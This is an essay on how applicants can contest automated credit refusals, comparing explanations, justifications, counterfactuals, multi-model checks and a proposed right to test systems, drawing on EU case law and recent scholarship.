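In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski argues that credit law should require more than an explanation of the model. Górski argues that most explanation tools serve developers, who use them to find bugs and improve models. Customers who receive the same output learn either too little, such as that the lender used an AI system, or too much, such as a table of weights with no link to their own situation. In both cases the lender formally complies with the law, but the customer still has no basis for contesting the decision.

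Górski compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. Polish judges usually follow the expert, but they can't justify a ruling by citing the expert's opinion alone. They have to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. Górski wants banks to do the same and finds support in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the danger of requiring less, because officials relied on opaque risk scores that contributed to discrimination against families and could give no reason beyond the computer's output.

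This is a reasonable account of what applicants need, but less convincing as a reading of the law. "Significance and effects" could mean only the score's consequences, such as a refusal or a higher interest rate. European courts have also disagreed about much narrower questions. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights of the factors, while an adviser to the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the individual result.

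A justification can't replace the explanation, either. Górski would leave the model's exact workings unexplained and concentrate on how the bank uses the model. But CK had already received a respectable-sounding account of equal weights that apparently had little to do with her refusal. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules might catch a false income figure, but they would not necessarily catch an argument made up of true facts that played no part in the decision.

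### Showing that a refusal was wrong

An applicant who contests a refusal needs evidence. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. They call a decision contestable if the applicant can provide enough evidence to trigger a review.

By that standard, some counterfactual explanations are enough. If a woman learns that a lender would have approved an otherwise identical man, she has strong grounds to challenge the decision. Often, though, an applicant needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, sued after employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs because of a personality test. Learning that a better test result would have got him an interview would help his case, but he would still have to show that his illness caused the bad result and did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier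 jobs to support the second point, but another applicant might not.

The lender also has little reason to volunteer the counterfactual that an applicant needs. Many changes might reverse the same refusal, such as a higher income, a smaller loan or a different postcode, and the lender can mention the income and leave out the postcode. Requiring it to report the smallest change doesn't help, because there is no neutral way to compare a change of income with a change of postcode. Reporting every change soon becomes impractical, because somebody has to check combinations of characteristics too. A model might treat women and ethnic minorities fairly in general and still refuse women from one minority. With five characteristics that have two values each, there are 31 ways to change one or more of them.

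The Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, to state how different data would have changed the result, has the same problem. Such a statement may be true and easy to understand but useless to someone who suspects discrimination.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider the higher standard, evidence that should make the lender reverse its decision. They set aside disputes about the lender's values and ask when a refusal is wrong by the lender's own rules. The lender gains $1,500 from a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment and refuses anyone below that. A refusal is "epistemically" incorrect if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender records, is above 80%. It is "normatively" incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Refusing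 everyone with a true chance of 75% is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect for the three quarters who would have repaid.

Common explanations, even combined with sound common sense, can provably show only that the model is wrong somewhere near a loan applicant's case. Suppose LIME, a program that fits a simple model around one prediction, shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's estimated chance of repaying. That makes no sense, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake may be in the estimate for the larger loan, and the estimate for the loan the applicant wanted may be right. Most models have errors of this kind, so the lender could admit the mistake and still stand by its refusal.

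Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do better. One is proof that an entry in the data is wrong. An applicant might prove that their income is $40,000, not the $30,000 the lender recorded. If the model would approve the loan at $40,000, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Another is evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the models with and without it are both as good as possible. But the lender's model has no input for a job contract, so the applicant and the officer would have to negotiate over how much weight to give it.

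The third kind bears directly on AutoML. Suppose the lender reruns its whole search 20 times with different random seeds and gets 20 models that perform about equally well. For one applicant, 12 of them recommend refusal and 8 recommend approval. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40% of the models are wrong about this applicant. Unless the lender has a reason to prefer the model it used, it can't claim that its selection process is reliable for this person.

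That is a strong reason to look at the application again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than it may seem. A model picked at random from the 20 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. That isn't the chance that this refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, all 12 models that recommend it are right.

The check also takes a lot of computing. The lender would have to train 2,000 models to get the 20 winners, because many of the 99 configurations that lost the original search performed worse and can't simply stand in for them. But it would have to do this only once, and could then run every applicant through the same 20. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this kind of information, since it requires companies to minimize the risk of errors. The Court did not consider the question in *Dun & Bradstreet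 Austria*.

### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving people a right to test a system instead of an explanation of it. Someone told that their risk score was 0.73 and that they needed 0.80 may understand the refusal perfectly and still have no way to challenge it. Stewart would let them change the inputs and check whether the outcome changes, without seeing inside the model. For high-risk decisions, a licensed representative would do the testing.

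To find out where challenges fail, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In 120 of them the outcome was known:

| Evidence about the system | Cases decided or settled | Successful challenges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Partial | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| Full | 51 | 45 (88%) |

All six cases that failed despite full evidence were against online platforms. American law shields these platforms from liability for much of what their users post, and evidence doesn't help a person who has no legal claim.

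The large gap between 9% and the other two rows is weak evidence of what a right to test would achieve. People with strong cases are more likely to get evidence and to keep going. Stewart classified the cases alone, and in borderline cases counted claimants as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. A case could therefore be counted as having evidence partly because it was well prepared. There were also only 11 completed cases without evidence, and another 17 were still going on. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains much of the pattern and does not claim that access to evidence caused the successes.

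The better argument for testing is that applicants could choose the questions. Even if a lender prefers to talk about income, an applicant could change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access for people who suspect an error in their data.

Tests have limits too. If the model has no input for ethnicity, the applicant can't vary it directly and has to guess which other inputs stand in for it. A test also shows only what the model does. Suppose an applicant finds that the model approves people like them at an income of $45,000 but refuses them at $40,000. They still need an argument that the cutoff between those incomes is in the wrong place.

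### Correcting an entry or changing the outcome

Critics of explanations are mostly concerned with people who think a correct calculation treated them unfairly or misjudged them. Many applicants have simpler problems. For example, their file may list missed payments by someone with the same name. The Court of Justice pointed out that the GDPR gives people a right to see their data and check that they are correct, besides any right to an explanation. But a file may contain hundreds of entries. If an explanation gives three missed payments as the main reason for the refusal, the applicant knows which entries to check first. A legal argument about the bank's lending standards would not have helped them find the error. American law serves the same purpose by pairing notices of refusal with a procedure for disputing errors in credit reports.

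Other applicants accept the refusal and want to know how to get a loan next time. They may only need to know that they would have been approved if their income had been $5,000 higher. That would be more useful to them than a justification of the bank's lending policy or proof that eight other models would have approved the loan.

Such advice is reliable only if the model is stable. If the lender reruns its AutoML search before the applicant comes back with the higher income, the new model may put more weight on debts, and the lender may refuse them again. The applicant would then have followed the advice for nothing, even though the explanation was faithful to the old model. An applicant who plans a year ahead needs to know whether the lender will honour the advice, and they can't learn that from an explanation of the old model.
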